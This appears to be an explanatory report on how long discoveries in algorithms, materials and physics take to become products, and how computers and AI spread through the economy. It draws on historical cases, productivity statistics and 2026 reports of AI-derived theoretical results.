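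Researchers tried compressed sensing on real MRI scans within about a year of the main papers in 2006. The magnets didn't need to change, but early reconstructions were too slow for a busy hospital, and manufacturers had to show that the missing measurements didn't hide anything a doctor needed to see. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first products, from Siemens and GE, in 2017.

An algorithm can reach users in months or a few years if it runs on machines people already own and one company can adopt it alone. Standards and medical approval add about a decade, and a lack of suitable hardware can add several decades.

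### Why a theorem may change no product

Many important results about algorithms never reach a product, because theorists and engineers focus on different problems. Theorists usually study the worst case, which is how running time grows with problem size on the hardest problem of each size, while engineers care about the problems they actually have.

Linear programming is the standard example. The limits in a linear program enclose a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, one can generally be found at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about a million billion when n is 50. On real problems, the number of steps is usually only a few times the number of limits.

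In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never has this explosion. The news reached the front page of the New York Times. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in n dimensions, that is large enough to contain a solution. It then tests the centre. If the centre breaks one of the limits, that limit rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the method draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. Each step multiplies the volume by about

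e^(−1/(2(n + 1))).

With 1,000 variables, the volume falls by only 0.05% per step. To narrow the search tenfold in every direction, the method must reduce the volume by a factor of 10^1000, which takes about

2 × 1,001 × 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 4.6 million steps.

Each step of the ellipsoid method also updates a table of a million numbers, and all of this work gains one decimal digit of accuracy. The simplex method might finish the whole problem in a few thousand steps. The ellipsoid method shrinks the volume by nearly the same amount at every step, so it runs close to its worst case even on easy problems, while the simplex method rarely comes near its worst case.

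Companies kept using the simplex method, but Khachiyan's theorem showed that a method with a good worst-case bound existed and encouraged people to look for a practical one. Karmarkar's bound was better by a factor of about n^2.5, and his method was also fast on real problems. Counting from 1979, the market lag for this line of work was nine years, although the first product used a different algorithm from Khachiyan's.

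Testing for prime numbers has a similar history. In 2002 three computer scientists in India found the first efficient test that is always right and doesn't rely on any unproved assumption. Encryption software generally still uses an older randomised test. It is much faster, and programmers can make its chance of error as small as they like.

### What AI's results have changed so far

The quickest AI result to reach users was a small improvement to sorting. AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, wrote low-level programs as a game in which each move added an instruction, and it scored each program on correctness and speed. For sorting three items, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routines went into a standard library for the C++ programming language in 2022, the year before DeepMind published the paper, so the market lag counted from publication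 was negative.

Programs that call the library benefited without any changes, and existing tests could check that the new code worked. The gains were up to 70% for sequences of five items but only about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. Human programmers also caught up quickly. Cassio Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* appeared within two months of the paper. Google followed the same pattern with a later system, AlphaEvolve, announcing a better scheduling rule for its data centres when the rule was already in use. In both cases the developers were looking for something to install, while the best-known results of 2026 answered theoretical questions.

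**3-SAT** is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

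Chip designers solve close relatives of 3-SAT every day, for example to check that two versions of a circuit behave identically. Their programs often handle problems with millions of variables, because real circuits have regularities that the worst cases lack. A better worst-case bound may therefore not help them. The best earlier guarantee for 3-SAT was about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, or 2^(0.386n). A hypothetical new algorithm that took 2^(10n/log₂ n) steps would refute the exponential time hypothesis, but it would beat the old guarantee only above about 62 million variables, where both would need around 2^(24 million) steps.

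So far, the reported changes affect only theory. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis and its stronger version to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, including the exact comparison of two long strings of text or DNA. Those arguments have lost their support, which gives researchers a reason to look for faster methods. No such method has come from this yet, so there is no starting date from which to measure the time to a product.

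**Linear programming.** In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is an algorithm with a good worst-case bound on the number of arithmetic steps, which, unlike the bounds for the ellipsoid method and Karmarkar's method, doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Commercial software mostly works with numbers of about 16 digits, so removing this dependence makes little difference to its users. Whether they benefit will depend on how well the algorithm performs on real schedules and supply chains, as was the case with Karmarkar's method.

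The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of a many-sided solid. Since the simplex method follows edges, it must be slow on some problems, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge. Airlines have no reason to stop using the method, because they already knew that slow cases existed and rarely encountered them.

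**Lattice cryptography.** In security, a theorem can change what people buy without being part of any product. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption then in common use. Nobody had such a computer, but the threat eventually led the US standards agency, NIST, to run a competition for replacements. In 2024, 30 years after Shor's result, NIST published the first main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

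On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far slower than an exponential.

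The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack within days. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve, but it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

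US officials urged a faster switch that week. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they were responding to unpublished discoveries about the older cryptography still in use, which Britain's cybersecurity agency described as separate from Anthropic's work. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Organisations that follow the advice will still have to find and replace the old encryption in their software, payment terminals and other equipment, some of which was never designed to be updated.

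## How long do discoveries in physics and materials take to become products?

Materials scientists have said for three decades that a new material takes about 20 years to reach the market, though Zhang Zengzhi estimates 10 to 20 years. *Faster* (King, 2019) traces the rule to Thomas Eagar, a materials engineer at MIT. In 1995 he published nine examples of 20-year gaps, dating from the mid-nineteenth century to the late twentieth, in the magazine Technology Review.

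### What the 20-year rule measures

Eagar described the article, *Bringing New Materials to Market*, in a 2016 lecture, saying that the 20 years run from a material's discovery to its large-scale production. The rule therefore covers the market lag and part of the diffusion lag, though people often quote it as the time to a first product.

Eagar used the rule to explain why venture capitalists avoid materials companies. An investor who requires a return of r a year needs each dollar to become (1 + r)^t dollars after t years. Eagar said in the lecture that a dollar invested at 8% must return $20 after 20 years. The correct figure is 1.08^20, or about $4.66, but investors want far more than 8% from a risky company. *Beating the System* (Musso 2005), a thesis that Eagar supervised, used a required return of about 20.5%, five points above the stock market's average over the previous decade. At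 that rate a dollar must return $42 after 20 years but only $2.54 after five. A long lag can therefore lower p as well as delay products, because companies drop materials that might eventually have sold.

Alexander King, the founding director of a US government research centre on scarce materials, disputes that 20 years is the norm. King argues that a study of every material developed in a laboratory would find many that took longer or never sold, and some that arrived much sooner. Neodymium magnets entered commercial production in 1986, two years after the papers announcing them. A family of aluminium–cerium casting alloys took three years. A solder of tin, silver and copper, invented in 1994, became the worldwide standard for electronics in 2006, after governments moved to restrict lead.

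King's fast materials all met a need that manufacturers already had, while Eagar's slow ones offered new abilities, so somebody first had to invent products that used them. This plausibly explains the difference in speed, but King picked fast cases just as Eagar had picked slow ones, and some of King's dates make development look faster than it was. For example, the magnets' inventors had the material a year or two before they published. King also includes a stiffer aluminium alloy that Apple introduced a year after an earlier iPhone proved easy to bend, but acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows when work on the alloy began.

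### Did the Materials Genome Initiative halve the time?

The US government adopted a version of the rule in June 2011, when President Barack Obama launched the Materials Genome Initiative. The initiative aimed to develop materials at least twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost, by combining experiments with computer models and shared data. Its founding document, the National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), gave the usual time from initial research to first use as 10 to 20 years. It cited the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s. But Sony was already selling the battery in 1991, so the time to first use was about 15 years.

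*The Materials Genome Initiative* (Wadia, 2012), a talk by a White House official, included a chart of delays for Teflon, Velcro, titanium and other materials, credited to Eagar's 1995 article, with the comment "We need to do better!"

Later documents repeated the figure in slightly different forms. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative* (2014), a strategic plan, gave "20 years or more". The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) gave 10 to 20 years or more and supported this with the same lithium-ion example. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gave 15 to 20 years to reach widespread adoption. These figures have different end points and partly repeat one another, so their agreement adds little evidence.

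To find out whether the initiative had halved the time, the government needed to know how long development took before. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) found that nobody had a consistent way to measure it. NIST proposed four stages, each with a defined start and end:

- **Design:** from a stated intention to find a material for a particular use to a list of candidates.
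- **Development:** from making laboratory samples to choosing a composition and a way to produce it.
- **Manufacturing:** from trials at production scale to a settled process and specification.
- **Deployment:** from the material going on sale to the first commercial use of a complete product containing it.

NIST tried the scheme on a high-strength steel and a glass for phone screens but published no durations. The scheme suits materials that a company sets out to find. Physicists were not looking for a better power cable when they discovered high-temperature superconductors, so the scheme would start timing that case years after the discovery, if at all.

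Two years later, NIST published estimates based on interviews with more than 120 industry experts. *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (Scott, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) put the average time to market at 10.2 years and estimated that better data, models and production facilities could cut it to 6.6 years. The forecast saving of about 35% is short of the initiative's goal.

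Scott and colleagues also estimate p, which is rare in this field. Companies started 9.8 projects for each material they deployed, which implies a success rate of about 10%. About 70% of projects ended before development began, and 35% of those that reached development succeeded. These figures come from experts' judgement. They cover only projects that companies chose to start, so p is probably lower for laboratory discoveries in general.

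Nobody seems to have measured the initiative's overall effect on development times. The published evidence is mostly success stories. NIST's *Data Driven* reports that General Electric used materials data and computer models to develop jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple's watches took about two years. Nobody developed the same alloys by the old method for comparison, and NIST describes these as methods the initiative was meant to spread, so the time saved can't all be attributed to the initiative.

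In *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, Friedersdorf and Warren (2025) mention new alloys for a Navy aircraft and American coins that took a fraction of the traditional time to develop. Both are government officials, and Warren directed NIST's part of the initiative, but they are fairly frank about its limits. The methods have worked best for metals, where engineers had 50 years of modelling to draw on, and for materials close to existing ones. A lack of experimental data remains the main bottleneck. In *Revolutionizing Materials Science and Technology to Secure Our Future*, Vaia, Iannacchione and Rollett (2025) still say the traditional process takes 15 to 20 years or more.

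### Eight cases from physics and materials

The table below gives the same kinds of dates for eight well-known technologies. The first working result is the earliest laboratory demonstration of the device, effect or material. The first sale counts even if the product was minor. The last two columns use a later and less exact date, when a whole industry came to rely on the technology.

| Technology | First working result | First sale or routine service | Market lag (years) | First industry to rely on it | Years from first result |
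|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 1960 | 1961: laboratory instruments | 1 | Mid-1980s: CD players | About 25 |
| Transistor | 1947 | 1952: hearing aids | 5 | Mid-1950s: portable radios | About 9 |
| Graphene | 2004 | About 2009: conductive ink | About 5 | None yet | Over 22 |
| Giant magnetoresistance in disk drives | 1988 | 1997: IBM drives | 9 | About 1999: disk drives | About 11 |
| High-temperature superconductors | 1986 | Mid-1990s: radio filters for phone masts | About 10 | None yet | Over 40 |
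| Lithium-ion battery | 1979 | 1991: Sony's battery | 12 | Late 1990s: phones and laptops | About 19 |
| Blue LED | 1972 | 1993: Nichia's bright LED | 21 | Early 2000s: phone screens | About 30 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019: phone processors | 33 | About 2020: advanced chips | About 34 |

A technology that reaches the market quickly may still take a long time to matter. Companies sold lasers to laboratories within a year of the laser's invention, but an assistant to its inventor called it a solution looking for a problem, and most people first owned one in a CD player. Graphene reached the market about as fast as the transistor but has disappointed most people who expected it to replace silicon.

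First products often serve small markets, because a few customers will pay a high price for something that solves an unusual problem. Early transistors cost far more than vacuum tubes but needed much less power, which appealed to hearing aid wearers who were tired of buying batteries. Musso found the same pattern in plastics. Of the seven best-selling plastics in 1998, PVC was the only one whose first use, coating wires, was clearly still among its largest. On average, plastics entered one of their major uses 8.5 years after commercial launch, with a range of 0 to 27 years. This delay is in addition to the market lag.

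The history of the lithium-ion battery also shows that a product can go on sale and still fail. Exxon built early versions with lithium metal, which grew needle-like deposits during charging and could catch fire. Three later commercial batteries with lithium-metal electrodes failed after they reached the market, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*. Sony's version had no metallic lithium. The 12 years in the table are counted from 1979, the date Gross and colleagues also use. In *The energy-storage frontier*, Crabtree, Kócs and Trahey date the basic idea to the early 1970s, when researchers realised that lithium could move in and out of layered materials and so store energy. Counting from then would add several years.

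### From a laboratory sample to a sale

Most of the time between a discovery and its arrival on the market is spent on work that gets little attention when the discovery is announced. Each step from a test-tube sample to a bulk commodity needs different skills and resources, according to *Getting materials out of the lab* in Works in Progress.

Before a new material can go into a product, someone must learn to make it reliably. Blue LEDs took 21 years to go from the first device to a product, and most of that time went into this step. An efficient LED needs two layers of semiconductor, one with spare electrons and one with places for electrons to fall into. The 1972 device used gallium nitride, but nobody could make the second kind of layer in it, so the light was dim. The crystals were also full of defects, because gallium nitride had to grow on sapphire, whose atoms have a different spacing.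 In 1986 Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano, at Nagoya University, grew much smoother crystals by first putting a thin cushioning layer on the sapphire. In 1989 they made the second kind of layer by treating the material with an electron beam. Shuji Nakamura, at the company Nichia, found that heating the material also worked and was better suited to a factory. Nichia released its product in 1993, only four years after the first diode with both layers.

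Scale-up has been harder for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it by peeling flakes from graphite with adhesive tape. Manufacturers can now grow large sheets on copper, but usually have to move each sheet to another surface, which can tear or contaminate it. They can also make tonnes of small flakes cheaply for inks, plastics and coatings, but in these products the flakes lose many of the properties that made single sheets exciting. Better manufacturing alone wouldn't put graphene into processors, because ordinary graphene always conducts, so a transistor made from it won't switch off properly.

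Scale-up also costs more than discovery. Scott and colleagues estimate that a year of work at the manufacturing stage costs about 16 times as much as a year at the design stage.

A new part then has to work with everything around it. Chip makers draw circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first such images with extreme-ultraviolet light in 1986. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. After 11 reflections, the share that remains is

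0.7^11 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. The light source must therefore be very powerful. The Dutch company ASML produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. It delivered machines for trials in 2010, but their sources were more than ten times too weak for economical production. Suppliers also had to develop new masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and new light-sensitive coatings. Chip makers could wait because they had found ways to draw finer lines with the older light by exposing each layer several times.

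Qualification comes late because testers need samples made by the process the factory will use. The founding document of the Materials Genome Initiative put certification before manufacturing, and NIST questioned that order for this reason. If engineers change the process to reduce costs, they may have to repeat some tests. Aircraft makers are especially cautious. Companies developed carbon fibre in the mid-1960s, but according to McKinsey it took more than 20 years to find much use in airliner structures and more than 30 to become the main material of an airliner, the Boeing 787. In the meantime, producers survived on military orders and sports equipment.

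Cost matters too, though perhaps less often than people assume. Musso found that technical weaknesses and the changes customers had to make explained the delays in plastics better than price did. But the finding covers only plastics that succeeded, and high prices may have stopped others from succeeding.

Companies can save some of this work by asking manufacturers early what they will accept. King describes a search for a new light-emitting powder for fluorescent lamps that began with 12 families of material. The manufacturer ruled out nine after a short review, so the researchers avoided three-quarters of the planned laboratory work.

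### Why giant magnetoresistance was quick and superconductors were slow

Physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors and giant magnetoresistance within about two years of each other, and both discoveries won Nobel Prizes. IBM was using giant magnetoresistance in its disk drives nine years after its discovery, and within a few more years nearly every new drive used it. Superconducting power cables are still rare 40 years after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors.

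**Giant magnetoresistance** is a large change in the electrical resistance of a stack of thin metal layers when a magnetic field acts on it. The simplest stack has two magnetic layers with a non-magnetic one between them. Each electron has a property called spin, which points one of two ways. Electrons whose spin matches a magnetic layer's magnetisation meet a low resistance r in that layer, while the others meet a higher resistance R.

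When both layers point the same way, one group of electrons meets r twice and the other meets R twice. The two groups carry current side by side, so the total resistance is

2rR / (r + R).

When the layers point in opposite directions, each group meets r once and R once, and the total is

(r + R) / 2.

The second total is higher than the first by the fraction

(R − r)² / (4rR).

If R is twice r, the resistance rises by 12.5%. A disk drive stores data as tiny magnetised patches. A sensor that responds this strongly can read smaller patches, so the disk can hold more data.

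Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg independently discovered giant magnetoresistance in layers that were slow and expensive to grow. Fert's largest changes in electrical resistance also required intense cold and strong magnetic fields. By 1990, Stuart Parkin's group at IBM had shown that layers made by sputtering, a fast coating method already common in industry, could show the effect at room temperature. The group then redesigned the layers so that a disk's weak magnetic field could switch one of them. IBM's drives already read data with a less sensitive magnetic sensor, so the company could replace that small part and keep most of the drive. IBM also released new models often, and customers would pay for more storage without needing to know how it worked.

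**High-temperature superconductors** carry current without resistance at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. The first one, from 1986, needed more cooling, but early in 1987 physicists found one that worked with liquid nitrogen. These materials are brittle ceramics made of many small crystals, and the maximum current that can cross from one crystal to the next falls roughly tenfold for every 10 degrees of misalignment between them. A tape for power cables must therefore keep its crystals aligned to within a few degrees over hundreds of metres. Manufacturers took about two decades to produce such tape in useful lengths, by growing a thin superconducting film on specially prepared metal.

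A utility that buys a superconducting cable also needs refrigeration, new joints and staff who can repair them. Copper is cheap and needs none of this. Utilities also expect a cable to last for decades. A 600-metre superconducting cable on Long Island began carrying power in 2008, but most later ones have also been short, for places where a conventional cable wouldn't fit. Makers of hospital scanners, another possible market, already had a reliable superconducting wire that works in liquid helium. Companies developing fusion reactors have recently become large buyers of high-temperature superconducting tape, although they don't yet sell power.

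The difference fits King's explanation. IBM put a better sensor into a product that people were already buying, while the superconductors needed new equipment around them and had to compete with copper. Research effort can't explain the difference, since thousands of physicists rushed to work on superconductors in 1987.

### What range do the cases support?

The eight market lags range from 1 to 33 years, with a median of about 10. Six are between 5 and 21 years, which is probably a fair range for a successful discovery in these fields. The median time until an industry relied on the technology was much longer, between about 24 and 28 years, counting the two unfinished cases as longer than their current ages. The 20-year rule is therefore roughly right for large-scale use, which is how Eagar defined it, but 20 years is about twice the median time to a first sale.

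Eight cases are too few to give a precise median. Even if they were a random sample of all successful discoveries, the true median could lie anywhere between 5 and 21 years, with about 93% confidence. These cases are also famous, and the median changes considerably with the choice of cases. Replacing the laser and the transistor with solar power and the gas turbine, as dated by Gross and colleagues, raises the median market lag to 16.5 years. Replacing the blue LED and extreme-ultraviolet lithography with King's magnets and aluminium–cerium alloys lowers it to 5 years.

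The choice of starting date can matter as much. The blue LED reached the market 21 years after the first dim device but 4 years after the first efficient design. A forecaster should count from the date when the earlier technology was at the same stage as the new result. An AI-proposed material that nobody has made is at an earlier stage than any of the eight were at their starting dates, so it needs extra time to be made.

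Like the five algorithms, these eight technologies all reached the market, so they can't supply p. The table also leaves out products that went on sale and then disappeared, such as bubble memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic regions and which most manufacturers abandoned in the 1980s. Scott and colleagues' 10% is a rough substitute. If p is 0.1 and half of the eventual products arrive within 10 years, a new project has a

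0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

or 5%, chance of reaching the market in that time. The chance is probably lower for a discovery that no company has yet decided to develop.

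## How did computers spread from a few uses to the wider economy?

A product can be on sale for decades before it makes a country noticeably more productive. In 1951 a British company became the first to run a routine office job on a computer, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995. That lag of about 44 years is close to the roughly 40 years it took electric power to raise productivity in American factories.

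### From firing tables to payrolls

Governments paid for most of the early electronic computers. From 1944, British codebreakers used Colossus to help decipher German messages. The US Army commissioned ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables, but its builders finished it only in late 1945, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

J. Lyons, a British company that ran a chain of tea shops, built its own computer, LEO, and used it to value the weekly output of its bakeries. In 1954 General Electric began running the payroll of its appliance works in Kentucky on a UNIVAC computer. Payroll suited these computers because it applies the same few calculations to thousands of people, and because large companies already kept the records on punched cards and used other machines for part of the work.

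Banks had more to change, because computers couldn't read the cheques that clerks sorted by hand. Bank of America and the Stanford Research Institute solved this by printing account numbers in magnetic ink. They demonstrated a working system in 1955, but it entered regular service only in 1959, after American banks agreed on a standard for the numbers.

The United States had a few hundred computers in 1955 and about 5,000 in 1960. Many smaller firms began using computers during the 1960s with IBM's 1401, which they could rent from about $2,500 a month. Even then, most employees never touched a computer. They sent their figures to a data-processing department and waited for a printout.

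Personal computers brought computing to many more workers after the first popular spreadsheet program appeared in 1979 and the IBM PC in 1981. According to Census Bureau surveys, a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, 37% did in 1989 and about half did in 1997. The internet then spread faster, from 18% of American homes in 1997 to 42% in 2000. Someone who treats the personal computer as the relevant invention could count from 1981 and get a lag of only 14 years before the gains in productivity.

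### Why electric motors paid off late

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that the slow payoff from computers had a precedent in electric power. Factories began using electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison started selling electricity, but in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the factory under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

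At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began dividing their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Others put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts, an arrangement called unit drive that became the most common method only in the 1920s.

Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of those costs. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in more light and add departments without stopping production. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers with good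 results were probably keener to report them, but the gains were far larger than any saving on coal.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6 |

The growth rates come from Devine's index of manufacturing output per hour. Productivity grew slowly while electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5% to more than half, and then much faster.

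Several things slowed factories' switch to electric motors. David emphasised that owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked, and a few old factories kept their line shafts into the 1960s. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors. Utilities did not make cheap electricity widely available until the 1910s, and in 1909 factories still generated their own power for nearly two-thirds of their motor capacity. Many owners also needed advice, and in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

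David calculated that the growth of motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also attribute the surge to a new kind of factory based on electric power. But factories changed in other ways at the same time. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, notes that professional managers were taking over large companies, and that Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors probably helped Ford speed up production, but nobody can say exactly how much.

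### Why computers were missing from the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. Businesses bought millions of computers, but productivity growth slowed. American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*.

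One explanation is that they still hadn't bought enough. The contribution of any kind of equipment to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by how fast the stock of it grows. If computers earn 1% of national income and the stock grows by 20% a year, they add

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in statistics that economists often revise by more than that. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of American businesses' equipment and buildings.

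Other economists argued that the statistics missed some of the productivity gains from computers. A cash machine saves customers a trip during banking hours but adds little to a bank's measured output. Griliches, who had studied hybrid corn, pointed out in 1994 that more than three-quarters of computer investment was going to industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance. Mismeasurement is surely part of the answer. But the output of banks and hospitals was already hard to measure before productivity growth slowed in 1973, so measurement errors can explain the slowdown only if they grew. They also don't explain why growth picked up in 1995.

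David's own explanation was that companies hadn't yet made the complementary investments, such as training staff and reorganising work. The best evidence for this comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, extra computers raised output by about as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large, which is what we would expect if companies needed several years to learn how to use them. The companies that bought more computers may simply have been better run, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gain grew over time.

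The shortage of computers and the slow reorganisation could both have contributed to the delay, and together they explain it better than mismeasurement does. The difference between them matters to a forecaster because a shortage ends when prices fall and companies buy more, while reorganisation takes years even if the equipment is free.

### Were the later gains broad or lasting?

From 1995 to 2004, American output per hour grew by about 3% a year, twice as fast as in the previous two decades. Computer prices, adjusted for quality, had begun to fall about twice as fast as before, and companies bought far more computers. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to making and using information technology.

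Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that, after allowing for the business cycle, productivity had accelerated only in factories making durable goods, above all computers. The consulting firm McKinsey concluded a year later that six of 59 industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration. One was retailing, where Walmart had used computers to manage its stock and competitors copied it.

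Later evidence weakened Gordon's case. In 2002, Kevin Stiroh found that productivity growth had sped up in nearly two-thirds of the industries he studied, and that those using the most information technology had gained more. Productivity also kept growing quickly after the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, so the boom in demand can't have been the whole cause.

The sceptics were right that the faster growth wouldn't last, and it fell back to about 1.4% a year between 2004 and 2019. Over longer periods, ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, describes the computer boom as a temporary interruption of a stagnation that began in the 1970s. A more pessimistic 2014 study of American manufacturing, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, found little sign that, outside the computer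 industry itself, factories using more information technology had become more productive than others since the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise, it was because employment fell faster than output.

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for nine years makes output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and that gain remains when growth slows. One would expect a temporary boom with a lasting gain if companies mostly reorganised their warehouses and offices once.

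### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson published a model based on David's explanation. They start from the fact that official statistics miss some of what companies produce. Statisticians count a new factory as output and as an investment. If a company's staff instead spend a year redesigning their jobs around new software, statisticians count the hours worked but usually not what those hours produced.

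Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit of sales a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to reorganise the work. From the third year, all 100 serve customers again, and the better organisation adds five units a year.

| Year | Workers serving customers | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
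| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 105 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises above its starting point, so its graph looks roughly like a J. The productivity figure in the last column includes the reorganisation, valued at its cost of one unit per worker, and never dips. The company needs four years at the higher level to recover the 20 units of sales it gave up.

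The measured rise in year 3 is also misleading. In simplified form, the model gives

measured growth ≈ true growth − ΔI/Y + ΔR/Y.

Here "growth" means growth in productivity after allowing for all the labour and capital a company uses. Y is the previous year's measured output, ΔI is the change in unmeasured investment, and ΔR is the change in the return on past unmeasured investment. Suppose true growth is zero throughout. In year 1, ΔI is 10 and Y is 100, so measured growth is −10%. In year 3, ΔI is −10, ΔR is 5 and Y is 90, so measured growth is 15/90, or about 17%. The ΔR of 5 is the return on 20 units of investment that never appeared in the accounts.

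The dip would be much shallower for a whole country, because companies reorganise at different times. If a tenth of the economy were in the first two years of reorganising, national productivity would be about 1% lower. The dip depends on unmeasured investment rising, so it fades once companies spend a steady share of their time on reorganisation and earlier efforts begin to produce results.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity would be about 16% above the official level by the end of 2017 if it included the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment largely from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for a company's organisation as well as its buildings. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate is too high.

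The model is easy to misuse because a company that spends two years on a failed reorganisation shows the same dip as one that succeeds. An investor therefore can't conclude from a dip alone that a rise is coming.

### How many companies use AI?

Surveys in 2026 put the share of companies using AI between a quarter and nearly nine in ten, because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

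Large companies are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used it, averaged over the six surveys to early October. An executive order has since made the Census Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its survey question, which may affect the next figures.

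*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were at firms that used some AI. Much of the difference comes from company size. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of the workforce. If all of these firms used AI and no other firms did, adoption would be about 1% counted by firm and 56% counted by worker.

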